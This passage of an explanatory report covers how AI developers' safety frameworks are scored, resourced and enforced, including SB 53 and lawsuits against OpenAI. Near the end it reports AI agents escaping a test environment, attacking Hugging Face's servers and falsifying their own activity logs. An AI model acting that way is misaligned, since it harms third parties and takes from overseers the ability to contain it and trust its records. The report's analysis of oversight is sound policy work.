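| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best existing practice on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

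The bottom row describes an imaginary company that copied its rivals' best treatment of each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. At least one developer has therefore already written down much of what the others leave out. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy ordinary practices such as internal audit, on which seven of the 12 scored zero.

Even the imaginary company would score only 39% on analysis and thresholds, its lowest score on any part and the part that most distinguishes these documents from a list of principles. This may be because nobody yet knows how to turn a test score into a probability of mass deaths, so it is less clear that developers could do much better here soon.

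Nine of the 12 companies covered between two and four kinds of risk, and most gave no good reason for leaving others out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an Emirati company, scored above 10% for explaining their exclusions. Hardly any had a process for finding risks not already on their lists. As with a list of principles, readers of a separate document may therefore be unable to tell whether the company considered a missing risk and rejected it or never thought of it.

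These scores rate the wording of the documents. A company could get full marks for a threshold set too high to matter, and one with strong but unpublished practices could do badly. The ranking also depends on the evidence used. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%.

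The scores are also for texts from 2025. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since rewritten. The current version adds regular risk reports and outside reviews of some of them, which might raise its score. But it replaces some fixed commitments with public goals and arguments, which might lower the score. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a section on governance, which was its weakest area in the ratings. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the update an improvement overall but calls the new section "thin".

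### Discrimination in a catastrophic-risk document

A few developers cover both kinds of risk in the same framework. The 2026 International AI Safety Report notes that a minority of frameworks include discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. NVIDIA and Cohere both cover discrimination, and Cohere also covers child sexual exploitation.

Cohere says it excludes nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI because studies of these risks are "limited in their methodological maturity" (quoted in Stelling et al.). Discrimination easily meets that standard, because researchers have measured it in working systems for years. OpenAI and Meta instead ask whether a harm is severe and irreversible, which favours including biological weapons, while Cohere's emphasis on good evidence favours including biased loans. Two companies could therefore choose their risks quite carefully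 and end up with almost opposite lists.

Neither company seems to set a precise threshold for these added risks. On analysis and thresholds, Cohere scored 5%, the lowest of the 12, and NVIDIA scored 11%, the third lowest. The scores cover each whole document, so one risk might be treated better than the rest, but with scores this low, not by much. The apparent lack of a threshold is odd for discrimination, because an adverse impact ratio of 0.8 already serves as a warning level in hiring. The companies may lack one partly because they supply general models. A bank that uses such a model decides who gets a loan, and only the bank can compare approval rates.

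### Companies that grade themselves

Critics object that a developer writes its own rules, decides whether it has followed them, and can change them when they become inconvenient. The most damaging example in Stelling and colleagues is xAI, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

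Anthropic's record is more mixed. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and it then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the extra days had produced better tests and that a short deadline encourages rushed ones. That is plausible for a delay of three days, though a critic could say the company broke a rule and then loosened it. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic also reworded its thresholds for AI research and for new biological weapons, but this did not keep it from declaring the research threshold met a few months later.

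The February 2026 rewrite is harder to defend on those grounds. Under the old policy, Anthropic committed to keeping the risk from its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument depends on how rivals would respond to a pause, which nobody knows. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the firmer promise before having to test it. Stelling and colleagues also warn that if every company measures its risk against its competitors', they could all lower their standards together without any of them looking worse than the rest.

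More generally, the developers reply that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules. OpenAI's experience partly supports this, since it wrote its framework without anticipating the kind of accident that happened at Hugging Face. But flexibility also makes a promise hard to check. A company can revise a rule because it has learned something or because the rule has become burdensome, and the new text may look the same in both cases. Anthropic publishes a list of its changes with reasons, which helps.

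Outside review helps more. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the company's February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to approve the choice of reviewers and request a review. Anthropic still has some control over what the public sees. It could redact non-public information from the review that METR published in November, although METR had the right to say if Anthropic had redacted anything.

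Anthropic largely agrees with its critics on the main point. It writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

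## How a principle gets an owner, a budget and a safeguard

A principle becomes a safeguard inside a company only when someone interprets it, someone takes charge of it, a team turns it into a test or control, managers pay for the work, and someone with enough authority holds back a product that fails. Companies have made progress on most of these steps since about 2018, mainly for bias, privacy and explaining automated decisions. Researchers know much less about how the steps work for catastrophic risk.

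Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build or manage AI systems. Interviews were used in 106 of the studies and controlled experiments in only two, so the review is better evidence of recurring problems than of what would fix them. Most of the studies concern models that make predictions, such as credit scores, and few look at generative AI. The reviewers list OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that still need study. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research.

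### Interpreting the principle

A lender that promises fairness must first decide what a fair result would be. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 80 of the men and 60 of the women would repay. If the lender approved exactly those people, it would meet the standard known as equal opportunity, which requires approving creditworthy men and women at the same rate. But its overall approval rate for women would be 0.75 times the rate for men, below the 0.8 warning level that US regulators use in hiring. It could instead approve 80 of each, but then 20 women would get loans they wouldn't repay.

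According to Deng and colleagues, interview studies from 2021 to 2025 kept finding staff who wanted to use fairness software but didn't understand the differences between the main measures they had to choose from. Some ran every measure in the toolkit and picked the results that made the model look fair. Others deleted the column for sex and assumed this had removed the bias, although a model can often infer sex from the remaining data.

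More than 100 of the 161 papers describe guidance that is too abstract for daily work. For one, Bughin surveyed over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. Their organisations struggled to apply the guidelines that large technology companies publish, largely because the guidelines don't correspond to particular stages of building a system.

Staff also have to decide which principle comes first when time is short. Four of the reviewed surveys asked practitioners to rank the principles, and privacy came first in all four, probably because of data-protection law. Practitioners placed fairness and transparency among the higher priorities in Jakesch and colleagues (2022) and Khan and colleagues (2023), but below reliability, safety, accountability and accessibility in Pant and colleagues (2024) and Olson and colleagues (2025). Deng and colleagues think the results differ because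 the surveys polled different people in different settings, so the later rankings may not mean that practitioners lost interest in fairness.

Jakesch and colleagues also polled the US public. Practitioners were more inclined to put fairness ahead of a system's performance, while the public leaned towards safety and privacy. None of these results shows where people would rank the risk of AI helping someone make a biological weapon, because "safety" could refer to that risk or to a faulty product.

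### Finding an owner

Most large organisations now say that a department is responsible for AI governance, but the department varies. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index, reports a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. Information security was the most common owner, at 21% of organisations, followed by risk and compliance at 19% and specialist AI governance roles at 17%. Internal audit or ethics teams were responsible at only 5% of organisations. Another 5% had no owner, down from 9% a year earlier.

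Which department owns a principle could affect which risks get attention. A security team knows how to keep intruders out of a network, but it may have no one who can compare approval rates between ethnic groups or judge whether a chatbot's advice would help a novice grow a virus.

Having any clear owner seems to help. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), organisations that put a specialist role or an audit and ethics team in charge averaged 2.6 on a four-level responsible AI maturity scale, compared with 1.8 for those with no accountable department. Some of that gap may come from the scale, since governance is one of the five areas it covers.

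Even when a department is named as responsible, everyone else may assume the work is being done. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, studied product managers, who set a software team's priorities and prepare its products for customers. In earlier research, engineers and ethics specialists had described these managers as the people who decide, but the managers mostly thought the decision belonged to executives or another team. One said he trusted that colleagues had already approved the tools he used.

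Ownership is even harder to assign when several companies contribute to one product. If a bank builds a loan assistant on another firm's general-purpose model, only the bank has the records needed to check the assistant for bias, but it doesn't know how the developer trained the model. Deng and colleagues expect such gaps to matter more as companies assemble their systems from other firms' parts.

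### From occasional checks to routine work

The review shows the clearest progress in fairness testing. Before about 2023, many practitioners told researchers that they had never done any. Others looked for bias only after a public complaint, or found it by accident. Some had instructions to avoid public disasters, or respond if they happened, but not to search for harm. More recent studies describe permanent testing procedures, and teams that examine their training data for bias while still defining the problem.

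Explainability, the ability to give understandable reasons for a model's output, has developed similarly. Staff once improvised methods, but companies now set goals for it, and German practitioners described formal requirements from regulators, clients and their own risk departments. Common tools estimate how much each input contributed to a result. For a refused loan, such a tool might show that a short credit history lowered the score most.

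These tools can also give people false confidence. Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand, and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. Studies from 2023 to 2025 found the same habit.

Before 2022, teams often kept no documentation, so one team could not tell why another had chosen its data or its measure of success. Many companies now assign people to record these choices, along with test results and failures that users report. In some firms, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets. But standards differ between teams, models change faster than staff can update the records, and it is often unclear who should update them. Some practitioners worry that they are filling in forms that nobody uses to make decisions.

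The trend is probably real, but the interviews may exaggerate it. Researchers increasingly recruit people who specialise in responsible AI, and a fairness specialist is likely to work somewhere that tests for fairness. Asking the same people twice would give better evidence. Vaast asked 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and found that they saw ethics as more important than before, but this change in attitude doesn't prove that they tested more.

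The evidence from regulated industries is mixed too. A few of the reviewed studies looked at finance, healthcare and human resources, and found companies that formally required fairness testing but rarely supplied the expertise to do it. The US lenders that Black and colleagues interviewed had much more settled procedures and also faced inspections by government examiners.

Developers of the most capable models lack a common set of tests for either bias or weapons. Stanford HAI compared the results that seven of them reported for leading models of late 2025. Nearly all gave results on shared tests of ability, such as coding. On nine tests of responsible AI, including one for social bias and one for knowledge useful in making weapons, most entries were blank, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two. The blanks don't show neglect, since the developers also run their own tests,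 but they mean outsiders can't compare two models' safeguards as easily as their coding skills.

### What goes together with action

Some companies get further through these steps than others, and Smith and colleagues tried to find out what the more active ones have in common. They interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, most of them in technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries. About half of the survey respondents were product managers, and the rest worked in areas such as marketing and design. Google funded the research.

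About 77% of respondents said that they or their team were unsure what "responsibility" looks like in practice. That figure is a little doubtful because 27% ticked "none" in the same list of challenges, and the two add up to more than 100%. Still, about 80% had taken at least one responsible step in their work with generative AI. The most common was protecting private data (47%). Only 30% had tested for bias, 25% had audited a tool, and 14% had attacked a system to find its weaknesses (adversarial testing, or red teaming).

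The researchers then compared respondents whose workplaces had certain features, such as committed leaders or a set of responsible-AI principles, with those whose workplaces did not. They adjusted for the size of the company and its industry, and expressed the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

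A 20% chance equals odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means both groups have the same odds.

| Feature of the workplace | Lowest odds ratio among eight practices | Highest odds ratio among eight practices |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | 1.94 | 4.42 |
| Responsible-AI principles | 1.83 (protecting data privacy) | 7.06 (taking responsible-AI training) |
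| A policy on generative AI | 2.20 (auditing tools) | 14.44 (adversarial testing) |

Smith and colleagues describe these odds ratios as how many "times" more likely each practice becomes, which overstates the effect. If 20% of staff take the training at companies without principles, an odds ratio of 7.06 raises the odds from 0.25 to about 1.77, a probability of 64%. Staff at companies with principles would then be about three times as likely to take the training, not seven. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities only when a practice is rare, as adversarial testing is. But only about 43 respondents had done any adversarial testing, so the figure of 14.44 is based on very few people.

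All the ratios in the table are above 1, so companies with principles seem to take more of these steps, but the principles may not be the cause. A company that already tests its products might write principles to describe what it does. A third factor, such as a worried customer or a new law, might lead to both. An employee who cares about the subject is also more likely to notice the company's principles and to sign up for training. The researchers suggest that the figure for training may be high because companies introduce principles and training as parts of one programme.

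The survey also didn't distinguish between kinds of principles, so a company with one page on fairness and a company with a long list of very different risks would both count as having principles.

Clear incentives, such as rewards for responsible work, were significantly associated with six of the eight practices. The exceptions were protecting privacy and being open about data and models, which one person can often do without permission. Audits and bias tests need a team, a budget and a manager's approval. This may be why people acting out of individual goodwill do more privacy checks than bias tests.

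### Risks that companies recognise and risks they work on

The McKinsey survey also asked organisations which AI risks they considered relevant and which they were actively mitigating. Stanford HAI labels the results 2025, although McKinsey surveyed the roughly 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. Dividing the share that mitigates a risk by the share that considers it relevant gives a rough idea of how often organisations act on the risks they recognise.

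| Risk | Considered relevant | Actively mitigated | Mitigated ÷ relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 0.96 |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 0.85 |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 0.81 |
| Autonomous or unintended actions by a system | 44% | 29% | 0.66 |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 0.73 |
| National security | 12% | 6% | 0.50 |
| Physical safety | 7% | 5% | 0.71 |

If every organisation that mitigates a risk also considers it relevant, about 73% of those that consider fairness relevant are doing something about it. Far more organisations don't consider fairness relevant (70% of the total) than consider it relevant but don't act. Ignoring fairness could be reasonable for a company that uses AI only to summarise its own reports, but not for a lender.

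Inaccuracy and cybersecurity have the highest ratios, and both can cost a company money directly. As in annual reports, threats to the company itself get the most attention.

The ratio for national security is imprecise. With about 500 respondents, 12% is about 60 organisations and 6% is about 30, and rounding alone could put the true ratio anywhere from 0.44 to 0.57.

The survey's respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, so many of them were reporting on their own work. "Actively mitigated" could mean a large testing team or a single warning in the staff handbook. The sample also has no organisations from China.

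There is also no option for catastrophic risk. National security and physical safety come closest, but an organisation might tick national security because it fears foreign hackers and physical safety because it runs robots in a warehouse. These answers don't show how many organisations are working to prevent AI from helping with biological weapons. Public reports have a similar gap, since companies seldom say which risk a mitigation addresses.

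The share of organisations mitigating fairness risks appears to have fallen to 22%, but Stanford HAI's publications give different figures for 2024. The 2026 chapter implies that the share was 29% that year, a fall of seven points. In the previous edition, *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2025) gave 26% for the same survey, which would make the fall four points. Both editions contain the figures 26%, 29% and 31% for fairness, explainability and reputation, but they match them to the risks differently, so the labels in one edition are probably mixed up.

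The earlier round had 759 respondents. If both rounds had been random samples, chance could produce a gap of almost five points in either direction. A fall of four points might therefore be due to chance, but a fall of seven would probably be real.

Another survey shows concern about discrimination rising. Reuel reports that in early 2025, Stanford researchers and the consulting firm Accenture surveyed 1,500 organisations with revenues of at least $500 million. The share that considered discrimination a relevant risk rose from 29% to 35% in a year. In the McKinsey survey, the figure for fairness fell from 34% to 30% over a slightly later period. Different wording could explain some of the conflict, because Accenture's category also included toxic output and stereotypes and so could apply to more companies.

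Accenture also combined national security with threats to political stability under "societal risks", which 26% of organisations called relevant. McKinsey listed the two separately and got 12% and 4%. Surveys can bundle risks just as principles documents can, and the choice of headings changes how many companies seem concerned.

### The budget

Large companies spend more on responsible AI than small ones. Stanford HAI reports how much organisations expected to invest, including the cost of specialist staff, technical systems and legal services.

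| Annual revenue | Under $5 million | $5–25 million | $25 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 80% | 18% | About 2% |
| $1–10 billion | 59% | 32% | 9% |
| $10–30 billion | 44% | 43% | 13% |
| $30 billion or more | 18% | 41% | 41% |

The company that invests more money may invest a smaller share of its revenue. A company with revenue of $30 billion that invests $25 million spends less than 0.1% of it, while one with revenue of $500 million that invests $4 million spends 0.8%.

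Neither Stanford HAI nor McKinsey divides this spending by risk. A bank could put $24 million into network security and $1 million into bias testing, or the other way round, and appear in the same cell of the table. The nearest figures come from the earlier round of the survey, reported in McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, where about 55% of organisations were investing in reducing inaccuracy, and more than 50% in cybersecurity and in regulatory compliance. These are shares of organisations, not amounts spent, so they can't show whether spending on one risk reduces spending on another.

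According to McKinsey, organisations that invest $25 million or more report greater maturity and larger profits from AI. McKinsey calls the investment "a key enabler of sustained value creation", but profitable companies can also afford larger budgets, and McKinsey sells advice on the subject.

Managers and staff describe the shortage of money differently. In the McKinsey survey, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle and 48% named limited resources, but only 14% named a lack of executive support. More than 120 of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Researchers heard about understaffed teams, burnout, and deadlines that left time for only superficial bias checks. Both groups may be describing the same companies, since an executive who has approved a policy may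 feel supportive while the analyst who must carry it out lacks time and help. Start-ups have the hardest time, because a delay can threaten their survival.

### Staff and computing power

Some decisions about resources are public, often because employees told reporters about them. Companies have cut teams that worked on bias and other present harms, as well as teams that worked on the long-term control of AI.

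In 2021, Twitter's team for ethics and transparency in machine learning found that the company's software for cropping photos slightly favoured women and white people, and Twitter largely stopped cropping photos automatically. Here a principle had an owner, a test and a result. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off nearly all of the team.

Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team in March 2023. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that the team had already shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven. A former member said that product staff often read Microsoft's principles and did not know how to apply them, and that the team's job had been to show them how. The closure removed some of the people who did this work.

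Microsoft continued its work on responsible AI, though, and kept its central Office of Responsible AI. In May 2023 it said that nearly 350 employees worked on the subject, about a third of them full time. A year later it said there were more than 400, over half of them full time. It has also continued to publish a yearly report on this work. These are Microsoft's own counts, and they don't show how many of the employees work on bias, security or weapons.

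Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to its generative AI products. The move might have brought them closer to important decisions, or left them with less time and independence to object. In May 2025, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and other risks in new features. Meta said people would still handle new and complex cases.

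OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for catastrophic risk. In July 2023 it created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The promise was smaller than it sounds because it didn't include computing power secured later. If a company has secured 100 units and later uses 1,000, the 20 promised units are only 2% of what it uses.

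In May 2024 both leaders of the team left, and OpenAI spread the remaining members among other research groups. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never given it the promised share. The four years end in July 2027, but the team no longer exists. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much computing power the work has received.

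OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing, according to Constantin's *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). This figure is easy to confuse with the 20% promised in 2023, but the monitoring is a safeguard on current models, whereas the promise was for research on future ones. The computing used for monitoring also grows automatically as the models do more work, so it may survive better than a fixed allowance that a team has to keep requesting.

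No similar figure exists for bias. The monitoring cost shows that at least one developer now spends a good deal on severe risks, but not whether fairness work lost anything as a result. The cuts at Twitter and Microsoft came during much wider layoffs, which are a simpler explanation than a transfer of money from one kind of risk to another.

### Holding back a release

A test protects the public only if a bad result can delay or change the product. Deng and colleagues report that leading firms increasingly require AI products to meet risk thresholds before deployment. But responsible-AI staff often work to the product team's timetable and meet resistance from senior managers when their work would cost money or postpone a launch. Many companies also begin the work just before release, when the system's data and purpose are hardest to change.

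Personal rewards also favor releasing products. One product manager told Smith and colleagues that promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff". If a manager delays a biased lending tool by three months, the company can see the lost revenue at once, whereas applicants refused by the tool after its release might never learn that they had a claim. Few people will choose the delay unless someone above them has said that it won't damage their career.

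Some developers of the most capable models have formalized these decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets different safeguards for three stages. During research, the company contains a model in an isolated environment. Before and during use by its own staff, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. For public release, it adds protection against misuse. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next, so a problem can stop it well before launch, but the reviewers work for the company that wants to sell the product.

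Such conditions also have to cover changes after the launch. Stanford HAI reports that in July 2025 xAI updated its chatbot Grok and relaxed the filters on what it could write. Users soon shared examples of Grok praising Hitler, which spread across X within hours. xAI removed the posts and temporarily switched off Grok's written replies. No check on the original product would have caught a fault that came with the update.

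## Which commitments are enforced

A published commitment binds a company only if someone outside can penalize the company for breaking it. California already requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and to follow it, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The European Union regulates many of the same models directly. The binding rules on discrimination and privacy are mostly older and apply whether or not a company has promised anything. For example, a bank may not refuse applicants because of their race, even if it has no AI principles.

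The table lists the main routes by which a promise, or the conduct it describes, can lead to a penalty.

| Route | Who can act | What they must show | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws requiring a safety framework | The state's attorney general | A missing or false document, an unreported incident, or a breach of the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation; up to $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois |
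| EU duties for models with systemic risk | The European Commission | Failure to assess, reduce or report the risks | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US lending discrimination law | Applicants, regulators, state attorneys general | Worse treatment because of a protected trait; the status of unequal results alone is in dispute | Compensation, punitive damages, court orders |
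| EU privacy law (GDPR) | Data-protection authorities and individuals | Unlawful use of personal data | Up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher; compensation |
| California consumer-protection law | Public prosecutors; customers who lost money | An unlawful, unfair or misleading business practice | $2,500 per violation for prosecutors; court orders, repayment |
| Contract | The other party | Breach of a term | Damages, loss of the contract |
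| Securities law | Regulators and investors | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors | Fines, damages |
| Public scoring | Anyone | Published documents and conduct | Damage to reputation |

### State laws on safety frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made a voluntary practice mandatory. It applies mainly to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased models.

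The statute doesn't set the thresholds. If a developer promises to stop work at a stated level of danger and carries on, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million. If it promises only to consider stopping, there may be nothing to enforce. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause, and that the meaning of a "violation" remains legally unclear. A developer's lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the wording vague. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leaves slightly less room for this, because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

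A developer may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule would have required xAI to publicly justify dropping its draft thresholds in 2025, but it would not have prevented the change.

New York and Illinois copied most of California's design.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
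| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |

California, New York and Illinois all define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct. All three states list expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons first. The other two are crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. A biased lending model that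 wrongly refused loans to a million people would not qualify, because a refusal is neither an injury nor damage to property. California and New York also exclude help with weapons if anyone could find the information in a similar form elsewhere, so a prosecutor would have to show what the model provided beyond what a search engine could.

The penalties shrank while lawmakers negotiated. In California, the maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the bill gained an exemption for false statements made reasonably and in good faith, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. New York made a similar cut, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, $1 million is 0.002% of that revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public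 finding that a company broke its own safety rules might cost it more than the fine, but the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major release.

Defenders of the laws see them as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a first step that lets developers design their own practices and gives the state some means of checking them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument is reasonable if the state receives the evidence. Much of that evidence is confidential. For example, developers give the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but the public cannot request them.

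Illinois's law adds the most to the state's ability to check compliance. It requires a yearly outside audit, which the law firm Latham & Watkins calls a significant obligation with no equivalent in the other two states. The auditor checks whether the developer meets the law's framework requirements, not whether the framework is strict enough. The developer must keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

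Employees are the other likely source of evidence, since they may know about a breach long before a prosecutor does. California protects staff who assess or manage critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a specific danger to the public. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that these employees can sue over retaliation themselves, although only the Attorney General can seek the penalties. This particular protection doesn't cover contractors, or engineers who work on something else.

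### A hack that OpenAI did not have to report

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was an early test of SB 53. OpenAI's agents had escaped an isolated test environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face's servers. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, said the event "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

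The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, meaning that someone dies or is injured, or that a catastrophic risk comes true. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

According to Mission Local's account of METR's investigation, the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. They were taking a hacking test, which was not obviously designed to elicit deception. Officials could therefore have argued that the fourth category applied, though "materially increased" risk is vague enough to also support their reading that it did not. The agency told Mission Local that lawmakers did not intend to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a sensible aim,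 but here it meant that a law written to collect evidence about dangerous AI did not require OpenAI to report some of the best evidence of the year.

The public learned the details from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to admit. The investigators looked at 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to judge how well the company had responded. Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) that OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed.

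The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in other ways. In February 2026 it objected to the release of a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported the group's argument that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The Attorney General's office told the magazine it was committed to enforcing state law. In September the group said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). Outsiders can check this second complaint much more easily, by looking for the promised documents on the company's website.

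### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes on its first page, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Both are much older and broader than SB 53.

The first claim relies partly on OpenAI's promises. According to the complaint, the company assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, but it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs that agents had already escaped. If a court agrees, OpenAI will be liable partly because of statements that no AI law required it to make.

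Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). The gap is suggestive but not conclusive, because OpenAI might have used a narrower definition in public, and the state would still have to show that the company's statements were likely to mislead readers. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

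The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted only the 80 incidents, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a separate violation, which could make the total enormous because so many people use ChatGPT. The court orders Bonta is seeking may matter more than the penalties. They would require OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

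The nuisance claim concerns interference with rights that the public shares, so a developer could face it even if it had published nothing about safety. A deception claim depends on what a company has promised, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

Other states have used similar laws against very different harms. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive in June 2026, alleging that they concealed ChatGPT's dangers, including to children. The legal grounds include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Boone reports that by November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot. States can therefore apply general consumer law to both a teenager's chatbot conversations and a loss of control over hundreds of agents, without deciding which is worse.

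### Discrimination and privacy

An American who suspects that a lender's model discriminates can sue for the harm itself, which nobody can do under the three state laws on catastrophic risk. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an applicant who wins can recover actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and a group of applicants can recover up to $500,000 in punitive damages. The act also requires one form of transparency, because a lender that refuses an application must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

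The main difficulty is getting evidence, because a single applicant sees one refusal and only the lender has the records needed to compare groups. A regulator or an attorney general can demand those records, so the federal retreat from statistical tests for unintended bias matters so much. States can still act, as Massachusetts did when Earnest agreed to pay it $2.5 million. That is more than twice the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, although Earnest is far smaller than any leading AI developer.

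The software supplier may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued the company whose screening software many employers use. In 2025 a federal judge allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. The case could fail at trial, but a developer cannot assume that only its customers will be held liable for biased results.

Regulators can also stop a company from using a system. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition that falsely flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using such technology for surveillance. SB 53's penalties do not include banning a model.

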